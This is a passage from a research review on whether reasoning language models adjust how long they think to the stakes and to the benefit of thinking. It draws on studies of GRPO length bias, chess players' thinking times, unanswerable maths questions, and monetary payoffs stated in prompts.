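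Other results point the same way. In *RL in Name Only?*, a model that learned from both right and wrong answers wrote more than one that learned only from right answers. *R²PO* (2026) compared an early and a later stage of GRPO training on 100 grade-school problems. Wrong answers grew from an average of 281 tokens to 295, while right answers stayed at 212. The change is small, and there were probably few wrong answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that wrong answers were longer than right ones in a small Qwen3 model trained with GRPO, but they could be longer simply because the problems were hard for the model.

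*Cliff* (2026) disputes that GRPO favours length for its own sake. It measures the overall pressure on length by multiplying each answer's advantage by its length and adding up the results. If the two right answers in the example average 1,500 tokens, the total is 3,000 − 5,000 = −2,000, so the pressure is towards shorter answers. By this measure, GRPO lengthens responses only if right answers are longer than wrong ones. But the sum gives every token equal weight. If GRPO divides each advantage by the answer's length, the lengths cancel and the total is always zero, even though short wrong answers still get a larger penalty per token than long ones. The argument therefore works better for versions of GRPO without that division.

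Training on hard questions can also make a model write more on easy ones. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that responses grew even on questions the model always answered correctly. Those questions can't have caused the growth, because all the advantages are zero when every attempt earns the same reward. Words such as "wait" and "however" became more common on hard questions and, to a lesser extent, on easy ones. Such words can also lead to more of the same, as in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, where inserting one "wait" made another about 100 times more likely over the next 20 positions.

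The bias operates only during training, so it shouldn't make length change when a prompt changes the stakes or the price. Length should rise with the chance of failure, even on problems where thinking can't help. Researchers could test this by training the same model with and without the division by length. If the bias is responsible, the link between difficulty and length should be weaker without the division.

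### Imitating how people write about important things

People often write more when a subject is important. A reply to someone with chest pains is likely to be longer and more careful than a reply about which film to watch. A model trained on human text could learn to do the same, and think longer when a prompt mentions illness, danger or large sums of money. Its effort would then rise with the stakes even though it never compared the gain from thinking with the cost. Imitation is therefore the hardest of the five explanations to rule out with an experiment that only raises the stakes.

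There is good evidence that models inherit some habits of reasoning, but little evidence that they inherit this one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, produced "Aha", "wait" and suggestions to check its work when answering mathematics questions, even before reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did this more often, though these passages didn't necessarily make it more accurate. Fan and colleagues argue that a model trained on another model's traces can exaggerate their wordiness, but neither their findings nor those about R1-Zero involved stakes.

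If imitation explains the pattern, familiar descriptions of high stakes should lengthen thinking even when more thinking can't improve the answer, or when the price of tokens rises in proportion to the stakes. Unfamiliar descriptions should have less effect, such as a prompt that offers three blue counters for a right answer and explains elsewhere that each counter is worth 300 dollars. The researchers would need to check that the model can work out the value, because otherwise a lack of change in its thinking length might only mean that it had misunderstood the offer. Telling the model to hurry might shorten its thinking, since people in a hurry write less, but a stated price per token would probably have little effect. The final answer might also get longer when the stakes rise, because people who take more care often write longer replies.

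The table compares these predictions with those of the cost-benefit account, assuming that changing the stakes or the price doesn't make the problem look different or affect the model's confidence.

| Explanation | Higher stakes | More expensive thinking | Hard problem where thinking can't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing costs and benefits | Longer where more thinking would help | Shorter, unless the same length is still best | Little or no thinking, if the model can tell |
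| More steps to write | No change | No change | As long as the usual steps take |
| Learned length for each kind of problem | No change | No change | The usual length for that kind |
| Fixed level of confidence | No change | No change | Long if confidence stays low |
| Bias towards long wrong answers | No change | No change | Long |
| Imitation of human writing | Longer if the stakes are familiar | Shorter if told to hurry, little change for a price per token | Long if the subject seems important |

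## Does effort follow the benefit of thinking when difficulty is held fixed?

Thinking doesn't help with some very hard problems. For example, no amount of thinking will help a system answer "What number am I thinking of?" Other problems look easy but benefit from thought, such as a chess position that offers a free pawn but contains a trap that a minute's thought would reveal. A system that weighs the benefit of thinking against the effort it takes should think little about the question and more about the chess position, while a system that follows signs of difficulty may do the opposite.

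Some measures of difficulty are at their highest where thinking has least to offer. Barthelemy (2025), in *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*, measures how hard a chess move is to choose by how close the two best moves are. If an engine rates the best move Δ better than the second best, and a player can reliably notice differences of about Δ₀, the information needed to pick the better one, in bits, is:

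$$\log_2\left(1 + e^{-\Delta/\Delta_0}\right)$$

This measure reaches its maximum of one bit when the two moves are equally good and the choice makes no difference. With Barthelemy's value for Δ₀, a tenth of a pawn, two moves that differ by a fiftieth of a pawn score 0.86 bits, though choosing the worse one makes almost no difference to the position. People's average thinking time still rises with this measure when it is added up over the opening moves. Human thinking therefore follows difficulty too, so a study of benefit has to measure it separately from difficulty.

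### What a deeper search would gain

Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, did this with about 12.5 million games played in 2019 on Lichess, a website that records how long players take over each move. For each position, they had the chess engine Stockfish choose a move after looking one move ahead (depth 1) and again after looking 15 moves ahead (depth 15). The first choice stands for what a player might do with hardly any thought. At depth 15 the engine plays better than a grandmaster, so its choice stands for the best move. The benefit of computation is the difference between them:

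$$\Delta U = U(m_{15}) - U(m_1)$$

Here *m*₁ and *m*₁₅ are the two moves, and *U* is the chance of winning after a move, as the deep search estimates it, ignoring the clocks. If both searches choose the same move, the benefit is zero, however complicated the position. In one example, the depth-1 search takes a pawn with the queen. The deeper search finds that this allows an attack that begins with a rook sacrifice and ends in checkmate, so it offers a trade of queens instead.

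Players took longer over moves where thinking had a larger benefit in all 11 time settings studied. When the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, or 40 percentage points of winning chance, the average move took about 0.67 seconds longer in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds longer in ten-minute games, both about 1% of the starting clock. The relationship was modestly stronger among higher-rated players. Within a single player's game, the correlation between benefit and time was only about 0.1 to 0.2, so thinking time also depends on many other things.

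The link with playing strength could have been an artefact if the depth-1 engine resembled strong players' instincts more than weak players'. Russek and colleagues replaced the engine with a model trained to imitate lower-rated players, and the link remained. The main results also held when they changed the engine or the method for estimating benefit. They excluded the first 14 moves of each game (seven per player) to avoid memorised openings.

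A more basic problem is that Δ*U* depends on the result of a search that the player has not yet done. The researchers therefore also calculated an expected benefit, which is how much a player would gain on average by learning the true values of the candidate moves. They gave each move's value a normal distribution centred on the depth-1 estimate. The expected benefit is large when the distributions of several moves overlap, because any of those moves might turn out to be the best. This measure explained thinking times better than Δ*U* did. Even where the deep search confirmed the first choice, players thought longer when the expected benefit was higher. This is expected if thinking time follows the value of computation, because players can't know beforehand that a search won't find a better move. However, the calculation still uses some information that the player didn't have, because the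 width of each distribution comes from the deep search.

### What a second on the clock is worth

Many experiments assume a cost of thinking, but chess allows researchers to measure it. From the results of the games, Russek and colleagues estimated *V(T, U)*, a player's chance of winning with *T* seconds left and a position worth *U*. Thinking for *t* seconds is worthwhile if the better position makes up for the lost time:

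$$V(T - t,\; U + \Delta U) \;\ge\; V(T,\; U)$$

Each extra second spent on a move was a greater loss than the one before, and losing a second mattered more when few remained. A player who followed this rule would spend longer on moves with a larger benefit, but the extra time would grow more and more slowly as the benefit rose. The player would also think longer with more time on the clock or a larger bonus of seconds after each move. Real players did all of this. The match is qualitative, because the predicted average times also depend on how long each useful search takes a person, which the researchers had to approximate by scaling up the engine's search times.

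Within a game, players' thinking times fit the rule less well. Under the rule, players should speed up as their clocks run down, but they were slowest in the middle of the game. The time setting also shouldn't affect how long they think when the time left, the position and the benefit are the same, but it did. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may have learned a typical thinking time for each level of benefit in each time setting. That would be a heuristic that still takes benefit into account.

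The study also compares different positions, and those where thinking helps most may be harder in other ways. People generally respond more slowly when a choice is more difficult or has more options, and this alone could produce some of the pattern. For a reasoning model, researchers could reduce this problem by choosing questions the model fails equally often without thinking, then comparing those where its gain curve rises with those where it stays flat.

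Effort may rise with the benefit of thinking but still rise too little. Howard (2023), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, tested whether Lichess players spend the right amount of time on their moves. A player should stop thinking when one more second on the current move would raise the chance of winning by only as much as having one second less for later moves would lower it. The loss can be estimated from game results, much as in the other study. The gain is harder to estimate because people spend longer on difficult moves and still play them worse. Howard therefore matched moves by the same player, at the same turn and with a similar engine evaluation, in games with different time limits. The player had more time to think under the longer limit, so any difference in move quality shows what the extra time gained.

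Players often thought for too long. In 30-second, one-minute and five-minute games, the benefit of another second was about half its cost, though the five-minute result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. By a rough calculation, players in these games spent about 40% too long on their moves. For the weakest players in the fastest games, the cost was three to six times the benefit. For the strongest players, Howard could not reject the hypothesis that the two were equal. However, the method gives only upper and lower bounds on the benefit, so Howard could have missed smaller errors.

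Players also thought for too long when their clocks were low. Lichess beeps and turns the clock red when a player in a one-minute game has 10 seconds left. After the beep, players moved faster and made bigger mistakes, and weaker players reacted more strongly. Howard estimates that the saved time was worth more than the lost accuracy, although he can't rule out that some players then moved too fast. The clock had been visible all along, so some players must have been giving too little weight to how much time they had left.

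The weaker players do respond somewhat to costs and benefits, because they play faster under shorter time limits, but they don't adjust enough. A language model could be similar, so finding that it misallocates effort would not show that it ignores costs and benefits.

### Questions with no answer

Most tests of language models use a simpler contrast, between questions that have an answer and questions that don't. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed a necessary number from each of 582 grade-school mathematics problems. They also asked questions such as "What is the value of a?" with nothing else in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens in response to that question before answering that a equals 2.

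Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, made a similar comparison using competition mathematics and simpler word problems. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The table gives average tokens per response for selected models. The first four rows come from Fan and colleagues, whose counts include the final answer, and the rest from Liu and colleagues. The last column shows how often the model declined to answer an unanswerable question.

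| Model | Problems | Tokens, answerable | Tokens, unanswerable | Declined |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | Grade-school | 212 | 202 | 47% |
| o1 | Grade-school | 348 | 838 | 56% |
| o3-mini | Grade-school | 384 | 1,516 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Grade-school | 1,226 | 3,246 | 17% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Competition | 3,169 | 4,878 | 21% |
| Qwen3-14B | Competition | 3,768 | 3,713 | 54% |
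| Qwen3-14B | Word problems | 877 | 1,279 | 82% |

The reasoning models usually wrote more when there was no answer to find. Stopping at a fixed level of confidence would produce this pattern, and so would a training bias towards long wrong answers. The extra text is hard to reconcile with effort that tracks costs and benefits, unless it helped the models work out that they should decline to answer.

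Part of the pattern may be a habit that passes from one model to another. Fan and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model that had not been trained to reason at length and fine-tuned it on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables. Its responses to grade-school problems then became longer in general. They were also longer when a number was missing than when the problem was complete, which had not been true before. The model also declined unanswerable questions less often. It apparently learned a style from the 50 examples, which contain little information about when thinking is worthwhile.

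### Finding out that there is no answer

One defence of the models is that a solver may have to think for a while to discover that a question is unanswerable. A missing number is obvious in a short sum but may only become apparent halfway through a competition problem. The right response is to say what is missing, so the gain curve should plot the probability that the model does so.

It can even be sensible to think longer about an unanswerable question. A solver who searches ten places one at a time for the information a problem requires will find it after 5.5 looks on average if it is there, but must search all ten to establish that it is missing. This reasoning could justify nearly twice as much thinking. Qwen3-14B's 46% increase on word problems is well within that range, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote 2.6 times as much and o3-mini 3.9 times as much.

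The models also often questioned early on whether a flawed problem could be solved. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each reasoning step questioned the problem's solvability. DeepSeek-R1 raised this doubt in 95.5% of the grade-school problems with a missing number, first doing so at about the second step on average. An early doubt doesn't show that the model had good grounds for concluding a problem was unsolvable, though, because a model that questions every problem will also question the unsolvable ones.

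Liu and colleagues trained probes on the models' activations to tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones. The probes became steadily more accurate as the reasoning went on, mostly passing 80% by the end. This is good evidence that some of the thinking was useful, since it made the distinction clearer inside the models.

Yet stopping earlier often led to better responses. One existing method ends the thinking when a model's intermediate answers agree. With this method, Qwen3-14B used 1,375 tokens on the unanswerable competition problems instead of 3,713 and declined 66% of them instead of 54%, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 66.6% to 63.4%. Most of the thinking about the unanswerable problems was therefore not needed to recognise them, and some may have led the model away from the right response.

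Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested the effect of thinking time more directly. Their benchmark contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the prompt states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. They capped the thinking of s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter model, at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens. As the limit rose, the model solved more of the answerable mathematics problems, but it declined to answer the unanswerable ones no more often in one set and less often in another. A second open model showed the same trend, while the results for o1's effort settings were mixed.

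For these two open models, over this range of lengths, thinking about an unanswerable question had little or no benefit, even if recognising that it can't be answered counts as a benefit. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. The extra thinking may have helped them construct an answer rather than judge whether there was one.

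Agents that use tools give the defence more support. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) gave agents tasks that they could not complete with their tools. Three Qwen3.5 models used fewer tokens before stopping when reasoning was switched on, and for one of them the average fell from 7,080 to 2,510. A little thinking at the start can evidently prevent a long series of pointless actions, although reasoning sometimes led the models to suggest workarounds instead of stopping.

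### People, newer models and hopeless problems

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful comparison with people. Among the 83 of 126 participants who passed an attention check, response times did not differ credibly between answerable and unanswerable questions. These times include typing an answer or explaining what was missing, so they are only a rough measure of thinking.

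Reasoning models from six families wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones, and probably more, even though the prompt told them to stop as soon as possible if information was missing. They first mentioned that information was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning.

The researchers then trained four models with a reward for correct responses and a penalty for the share of the reasoning that came after the first mention of missing information. Before training, the models averaged 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones. After training, they averaged 591 on unanswerable questions and 689 on answerable ones, and they declined unanswerable questions more often. The original models therefore did not need to think as much as they did to respond well. But the training specifically rewards stopping when information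 is missing, and a model could learn to do that without learning to stop in other situations where more thinking won't help.

Some problems have an answer that the model can't find. *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on number puzzles that require combining three to eight numbers to reach a target. Unless the prompt invited them to give up, four of the models never did, and the fifth, DeepSeek-V3.2, did so less than 1% of the time. With such a prompt, Qwen3-32B wrote two to three times as many tokens when it attempted a puzzle it usually failed as when it declined one. This difference doesn't show how many tokens the model would have saved by declining, because it may have declined the puzzles whose difficulty was easiest to spot.

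The usual training reward gives a model no reason to decline. As Guan and colleagues point out, a refusal earns the same as a wrong answer, so if tokens are free, the model should try however small its chance of success. They trained two Qwen3 models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If *p* is the probability of success, an attempt then earns this on average:

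$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p - 1$$

Attempting a puzzle is better than declining only if *p* exceeds 50%. After this training, futile attempts fell from 65.5% to 7.0% for the smaller model and from 78.6% to 1.0% for the larger one. The training also used failed attempts whose final answer was replaced by an admission of failure. Those examples teach a model to be honest after a long attempt, but not to shorten the attempt.

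Some newer and more capable models use fewer tokens on the least solvable problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorts mathematics problems into four levels of solvability. Correct solutions are rare at every level except the easiest. The table gives the models' average output in that study, in thousands of tokens.

| Model | Level 0 (most solvable) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 (least solvable) |
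|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.3 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.8 | 63.5 | 61.8 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8 | 24.3 | 22.1 | 19.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 56.1 | 67.9 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT 5.4 Pro | 34.9 | 51.2 | 40.9 | 26.9 |

GPT 5.4 Pro's output rises and then falls, as the cost-benefit account predicts when problems range from manageable to hopeless. For Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini, the decline is larger when only failed attempts are counted. Claude's average for those attempts falls from 101,700 tokens at level 0 to 73,900 at level 3, so quick successes on easy problems don't fully explain the decline. The models also switched strategies more often per thousand tokens on the harder problems, which suggests that they abandoned each approach sooner.

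This is better evidence that effort responds to the benefit of thinking than anything in the studies of missing numbers, but the two kinds of test are hard to compare. A model may easily recognise a famous kind of unsolved problem and could have learned to write less about it, whereas a grade-school problem with one number missing looks almost exactly like thousands of problems that are worth solving in full. Even on the hopeless problems, Claude still wrote over 70,000 tokens.

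### Small networks that learned when to think

Reinforcement learning had already taught much smaller networks when to think. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) trained a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, to find its way through mazes. At each step, the network could either move or simulate a route based on its current habits of movement and then take the result into account. It had a fixed amount of time to reach the goal as often as possible. Simulating a route left less time for moving, even though the reward included no penalty for thinking.

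The trained network simulated more routes when it was far from the goal, and people solving the same kind of maze also paused longer there. When the researchers made the network simulate more routes before moving, it reached the goal in fewer steps, so the extra thinking was useful. But being far from the goal makes a maze harder and also makes planning more useful, so this pattern alone does not show whether effort follows difficulty or benefit.

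A network that plays Sokoban provides a cleaner test. The player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Guez and colleagues (2019) found that a recurrent network solved more levels when it had extra steps of computation before its first move. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) trained a similar network and noticed that it sometimes walked in a loop and returned to where it had started without moving a box, even though each step slightly reduced its reward. When they let it process the opening position several times before moving, it solved more levels and many of the loops disappeared.

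The free thinking time changed how much the network could still gain by thinking, but the level and its difficulty stayed the same. A network that paces whenever a level looks hard would have kept making loops. A network that weighs costs and benefits would stop once the planning was done, but so would one that paces until it reaches a fixed level of confidence in its plan.

Later work supports the idea that networks of this type plan. Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found representations of future moves in a Sokoban network's activations and changed its behaviour by altering them. The network began to benefit from extra computation at about the same point in training as these plans appeared. This explains why thinking time is useful to the network, but does not show whether it compares the benefit of more planning with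 the disadvantage of taking another step.

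## Raising the stakes on the same problem

The most direct way to test for cost-benefit sensitivity is to give a model the same problem several times, changing only what a right answer is worth, and compare how long it thinks and how often it is right. In the exponential example, raising the value of a right answer from $1 to $100 more than doubles the best thinking length but adds less than 2 percentage points of accuracy, so a test that records only the answers could easily miss the effect. Most tests on language models record only the answers, and economists have better data on people.

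### People offered a month's income

*Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested 1,236 students in Nairobi on reasoning problems that people often get wrong. One asked how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer, given that the disease is rare at her age. Others came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. Each student first worked on one type of problem for no pay and then on another for a bonus. The researchers randomly set the maximum bonus at either 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings. The larger amount, about $130, was more than a typical student's monthly income.

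Response times were almost the same with no bonus as with the small one, but about 40% longer with the large one. The answers hardly improved. Even with the large bonus, error rates ranged from 40% to 90% depending on the task. Only the Cognitive Reflection Test showed a statistically significant gain over the small bonus, of about 0.2 standard deviations. The 68 economists and students who forecast the results expected performance to improve by about 25% with each increase in pay.

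The extra time may still have been worthwhile. If a student earns 11,000 shillings for 160 hours' work, a minute is worth about 1 shilling. Another minute's thought is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of winning 13,000 shillings by 0.01 percentage points. The experiment could rule out only improvements of more than 3 to 18 points, depending on the task. For the same reason, if a model thinks longer at high stakes and its accuracy stays flat, the extra thinking was not necessarily a mistake.

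People care about being right even when nobody pays them, so the lack of response to the small bonus may not count against the cost-benefit account. Suppose a student tries as hard for nothing as if a right answer were worth $20. A bonus of $1.30 then raises the stakes by 6.5%, while a bonus of $130 makes them 7.5 times as high. If the original stakes justified 6,800 tokens, as in the exponential example, the small bonus would lengthen the thinking by 2% and the large one by 59%. A model may likewise have learned to try for a right answer whatever payoff the prompt states, so a test should use a very wide range of payoffs. A comparison between $1 and $5 could show no difference in thinking length even if the system weighs costs and benefits perfectly.

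Higher bonuses also raised response times, by over 40%, in Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves's experiment with strategy games. The researchers separated the effect of a player's own bonus from that of the opponent's, because a player may expect different moves from an opponent who has more to gain. Raising the opponent's bonus changed players' moves in the same direction as raising their own, but much less. Players who took longer tended to do better, even after the researchers allowed for bonus size and individual characteristics. Thinking may therefore have helped more in these games than on the problems in Nairobi, though slower players may also differ in ways the researchers didn't measure.

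### Promising a model money

A social media post claimed that language models give better responses when users offer them a tip. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) included offers of $1 to $1,000 for "a perfect response" among the prompt variations it tested on GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2. These models don't have a separate thinking phase to measure.

The same is true of the five models tested in a broader experiment, *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026): Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and small versions of Llama and Mistral. The researchers put short motivating or demotivating statements before 1,305 tasks, which ranged from explaining code to counting to a billion. They recorded the length of each response and had a language model rate its quality and apparent effort.

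Demotivating statements had the clearest effects. Telling the models that a task was meaningless made their responses shorter and worse in all five cases. Promising a $1,000 reward made them report more motivation and choose the task more often when they had an alternative, but its effects on effort and quality varied by model. Threatening a loss of money consistently lengthened responses and, in every model except Llama, raised effort and quality more than the promised reward did.

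The difference between gains and losses is hard to explain by the stakes if the sums are the same. Whether a good answer wins $1,000 or a bad one loses $1,000, the good answer is worth $1,000 more than the bad one. Nahum and colleagues point out that the difference resembles people's usual tendency to mind losses more than they value equal gains, which a model could have picked up from human writing.

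One of the demotivating statements also changes several things at once. It said that the task was probably too difficult, that effort would make no real difference, and that there was no point in trying hard. If the model believes the first two claims, it should think less because thinking has little benefit. But the last claim is close to an instruction to do less, which a model could simply obey.

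Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, did test reasoning models. They gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, decoding letters and counting the zeros in a grid. They used a neutral prompt and four others in a two-by-two design. Each of the four either promised 50 cents for each correct answer or said there was no payment, and either told the model it was a human participant or didn't. Each model attempted each task 20 times with each prompt.

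| Prompt | No payment | 50 cents per correct answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 68.1% correct | 68.6% correct |
| "You are a human participant" | 68.6% correct | 68.6% correct |

With the neutral prompt, accuracy was 68.5%. None of the differences was statistically significant. For particular models and tasks, payment sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it, with no clear pattern.

Reasoning models can write ten times as many thinking tokens in response to one prompt as to another, so Belotti and colleagues are wrong about these models when they conclude that language models have no effort to adjust. They argue that each query triggers a fixed computational process, whatever pay is offered. Several of the 23 models they tested were reasoning models, including o3 and GPT-5. They recorded these models' token use to calculate costs, but didn't report whether it changed when they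 offered money in the prompt.

The design also left little room for extra effort to raise accuracy. On four of the eight tasks, average accuracy was already at least 90% with the neutral prompt, and for addition it was 100%. On some of the others, the models may have misread the image, which more thinking might not fix. The researchers limited thinking and answer together to 2,048 tokens and marked any longer response as wrong, so a model that thought much longer for 50 cents could have scored worse. The experiment is good evidence that a small promised payment doesn't improve accuracy under these conditions, but it provides almost none about thinking effort.

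### A payoff or an instruction?

A user who offers $1,000 for a perfect response also asks for one, so a model that then works harder may be responding to the request rather than the money. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) separates the two by changing the payoff while keeping the request the same, then changing the request while keeping the payoff the same.

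The researchers first had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 60 giraffes or one jellyfish, and used the choices to rank the outcomes for each model. The rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices that the researchers had set aside for testing. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a fictional competition. The researchers told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would bring about a particular outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Other language models compared an entry written for a top-third outcome with one written for a bottom-third outcome, without knowing which was which.

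Excluding ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). This win rate didn't reliably rise when the model ranked the two outcomes further apart. Outcomes as large as saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize.

The models could do better when told to. Zhou and Ackerman kept the prize fixed as funding for a children's hospital and added a passage urging the model to make its best effort. Entries written with this passage won 76.8% of the time, and the improvement was statistically significant in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. The passage lengthened the failure reports by an average of 66 words, compared with 2 words for a preferred outcome. Even calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" raised the winning rate to 61.2%, without changing the payoff.

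These results make it likely that many apparent effects of tips and threats come from the instruction they imply. The same models wrote better entries when urged to, so they were not already doing their best. If better writing improved the chance of winning at all, the models had good reason to write a few more words when 1,000 lives were at stake.

A stated payoff did affect quality when it was plainly harmful. Entries that would have funded a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no stated prize, even after the researchers removed refusals. The models' work therefore depended on what the prompts said about consequences. A system that weighs outcomes would be expected to put less effort into helping a bad cause, but developers had probably trained the models to avoid the causes the researchers picked, so the lower quality may be a milder form of refusal.

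Zhou and Ackerman repeated the essay test with reasoning switched on and again found no benefit from preferred outcomes. They compared the quality of the essays, not the length of the thinking. Essays may also be a poor test, because thinking longer beforehand may not improve them much.

### Shorter thinking at high stakes

Only one of these experiments compared thinking tokens at different stakes. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) had 21 models play a manager who assigns projects to a human worker or an AI system. For each project, the model learned how accurate the human would be compared with the AI and how much the human would enjoy the project compared with their usual work. Each of 315 projects appeared at low, medium and high stakes, and each model made every decision 40 times.

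Of the ten reasoning models with available token counts, all but Gemini 4 used fewer thinking tokens when the stakes were high than when they were low. This is the opposite of the simplest prediction, that effort rises with the stakes.

However, raising the stakes also made the decision easier. Suppose the AI is 10 points more accurate, but the human would enjoy the project 30 points more than their usual work. In the same experiment, people's choices at low stakes implied that about 3 points of enjoyment made up for 1 point of accuracy, so they would find the two options about equally good. At high stakes, 11 of the 21 models needed more than 20 points of enjoyment to make up for 1 point of accuracy. Those models would clearly choose the AI, and more thinking is unlikely to change their choice, so thinking less could be sensible.

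The low-stakes results are harder to defend this way, because thinking for longer also gains little when two options are about equally good and little depends on the choice. All ten models used more tokens when accuracy and enjoyment favoured different workers than when they favoured the same one. The simplest explanation is that the models thought longer when the decision was harder, and that high stakes shortened their thinking by making the decision simpler.

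Collins and colleagues describe the token analysis as exploratory and conclude only that models may think less about some decisions when the stakes are high. The projects have no right answer, so nobody can measure how much the thinking improved the decisions. Different projects wouldn't fix this, because when accuracy and enjoyment favour the same worker, the choice needs no thought at any stakes, and when they conflict, the stakes change how to weigh them. A mathematics problem is a better test because its answer is the same whether it is worth $1 or $1,000.

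The table shows what each of these experiments can say about thinking effort.

| Experiment | Models | Reasoning models | Amount of data | Comparison of thinking tokens |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Nahum and colleagues | 5 | None | 1,305 tasks | No, only response length |
| Belotti and colleagues | 23 | Several | 20 attempts per model, task and prompt | Not reported |
| Zhou and Ackerman | 7 | Reasoning on for essays only | 8,400 pairs of entries in the main test | No, only quality |
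| Collins and colleagues | 21 | 10 with token counts | 40 decisions per model, project and level of stakes | Yes |

None of these studies changed the payoff on problems with a right answer and reported how the length of thinking changed. Whether current reasoning models think longer when an answer is worth more therefore remains largely untested, even though the test would be inexpensive to run.

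### Whether the model believes the offer

Enke and colleagues took care to make their payments credible. They used a laboratory that forbids deceiving participants, stressed in the instructions that everything would happen as described, and reminded students of the bonus on screen just before the main tasks. A language model has little reason to believe a prompt that promises it money, since it has no bank account and its training data probably contain many invented rewards. If it doesn't respond to a $1,000 bonus, the reason could simply be that it doesn't expect to be paid.

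A model that doubts an offer is real may still respond to its size. If the model gives every offer a 1% chance of being real, $100 has an expected value of $1 and $10,000 has an expected value of $100. The ratio is unchanged, so in the exponential example the larger offer should still more than double the best length. The response would disappear if belief fell as fast as the offer grew. If $100 had a 1% chance of being real and $10,000 had a 0.01% chance, both would have an expected value of $1. Very large sums may therefore be a poor way to create high stakes. Disbelief also hides the response if the model has other reasons to be right that are worth far more than the discounted offer.

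Models can also act on payoffs that they have no reason to think are real. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, had models choose between a certain sum and a gamble, without trying to convince them that anyone would pay. Claude Opus 5 treated an even chance of $5 or $15 as worth about $9.50, which is 5% below its expected value. It treated an even chance of $5 million or $15 million as worth about $8.5 million, which is 15% below. Three other frontier models also became more cautious as the sums rose, while two smaller open models hardly changed.

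In a second experiment, the researchers first used abstract tokens as payoffs, then added consequences such as extra computing power for an AI or money for a person. All nine models except GPT-5.6 responded, nearly always by becoming more cautious. Several were also more cautious on a person's behalf than on their own. Kimi K3 treated a gamble worth 10 tokens on average as equivalent to about 9.6 certain tokens when the tokens were its own, but only 7.8 when they belonged to a person. An experiment on effort might therefore work better if it promised the payoff to the user, which is also easier to believe.

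If these models didn't think longer when the sums rose, it would be hard to argue that they had missed the sums. But a hypothetical game only requires a model to choose as if the money were real, which it can do without spending more computation when the sums are larger. Mikaelson and colleagues measured choices, not thinking effort, so their results can't show whether the same payoffs would affect both.

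An experimenter could reduce the problem by making the consequences real, for example by donating money for each right answer and showing the model evidence of earlier donations. The experimenter would still need to check what the model believes, because this evidence would be text in a prompt, just as an invented reward is. A cheaper method is to state the payoff as the rule of a game, as in a multiple-choice exam, and to check that the model uses the rule when deciding whether to answer.

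### High stakes and a careful tone

A model that imitates how people write about important things may sound more cautious without thinking any harder. Cahyono and Subramanian (2025), in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, looked for the source of this caution inside Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model. They ran the model on 50 high-stakes prompts and 50 low-stakes ones, recorded its activations at a middle layer, and subtracted one average from the other:

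$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{high}} - \bar{h}_{\text{low}}$$

The result, *v*, is a direction in the space of activations. The researchers then added a multiple of *v* while the model answered low-stakes prompts and subtracted one while it answered high-stakes prompts. Adding *v* made the answers more hesitant, with more warnings and words such as "carefully", while subtracting it made them more confident and direct. Larger multiples had stronger effects.

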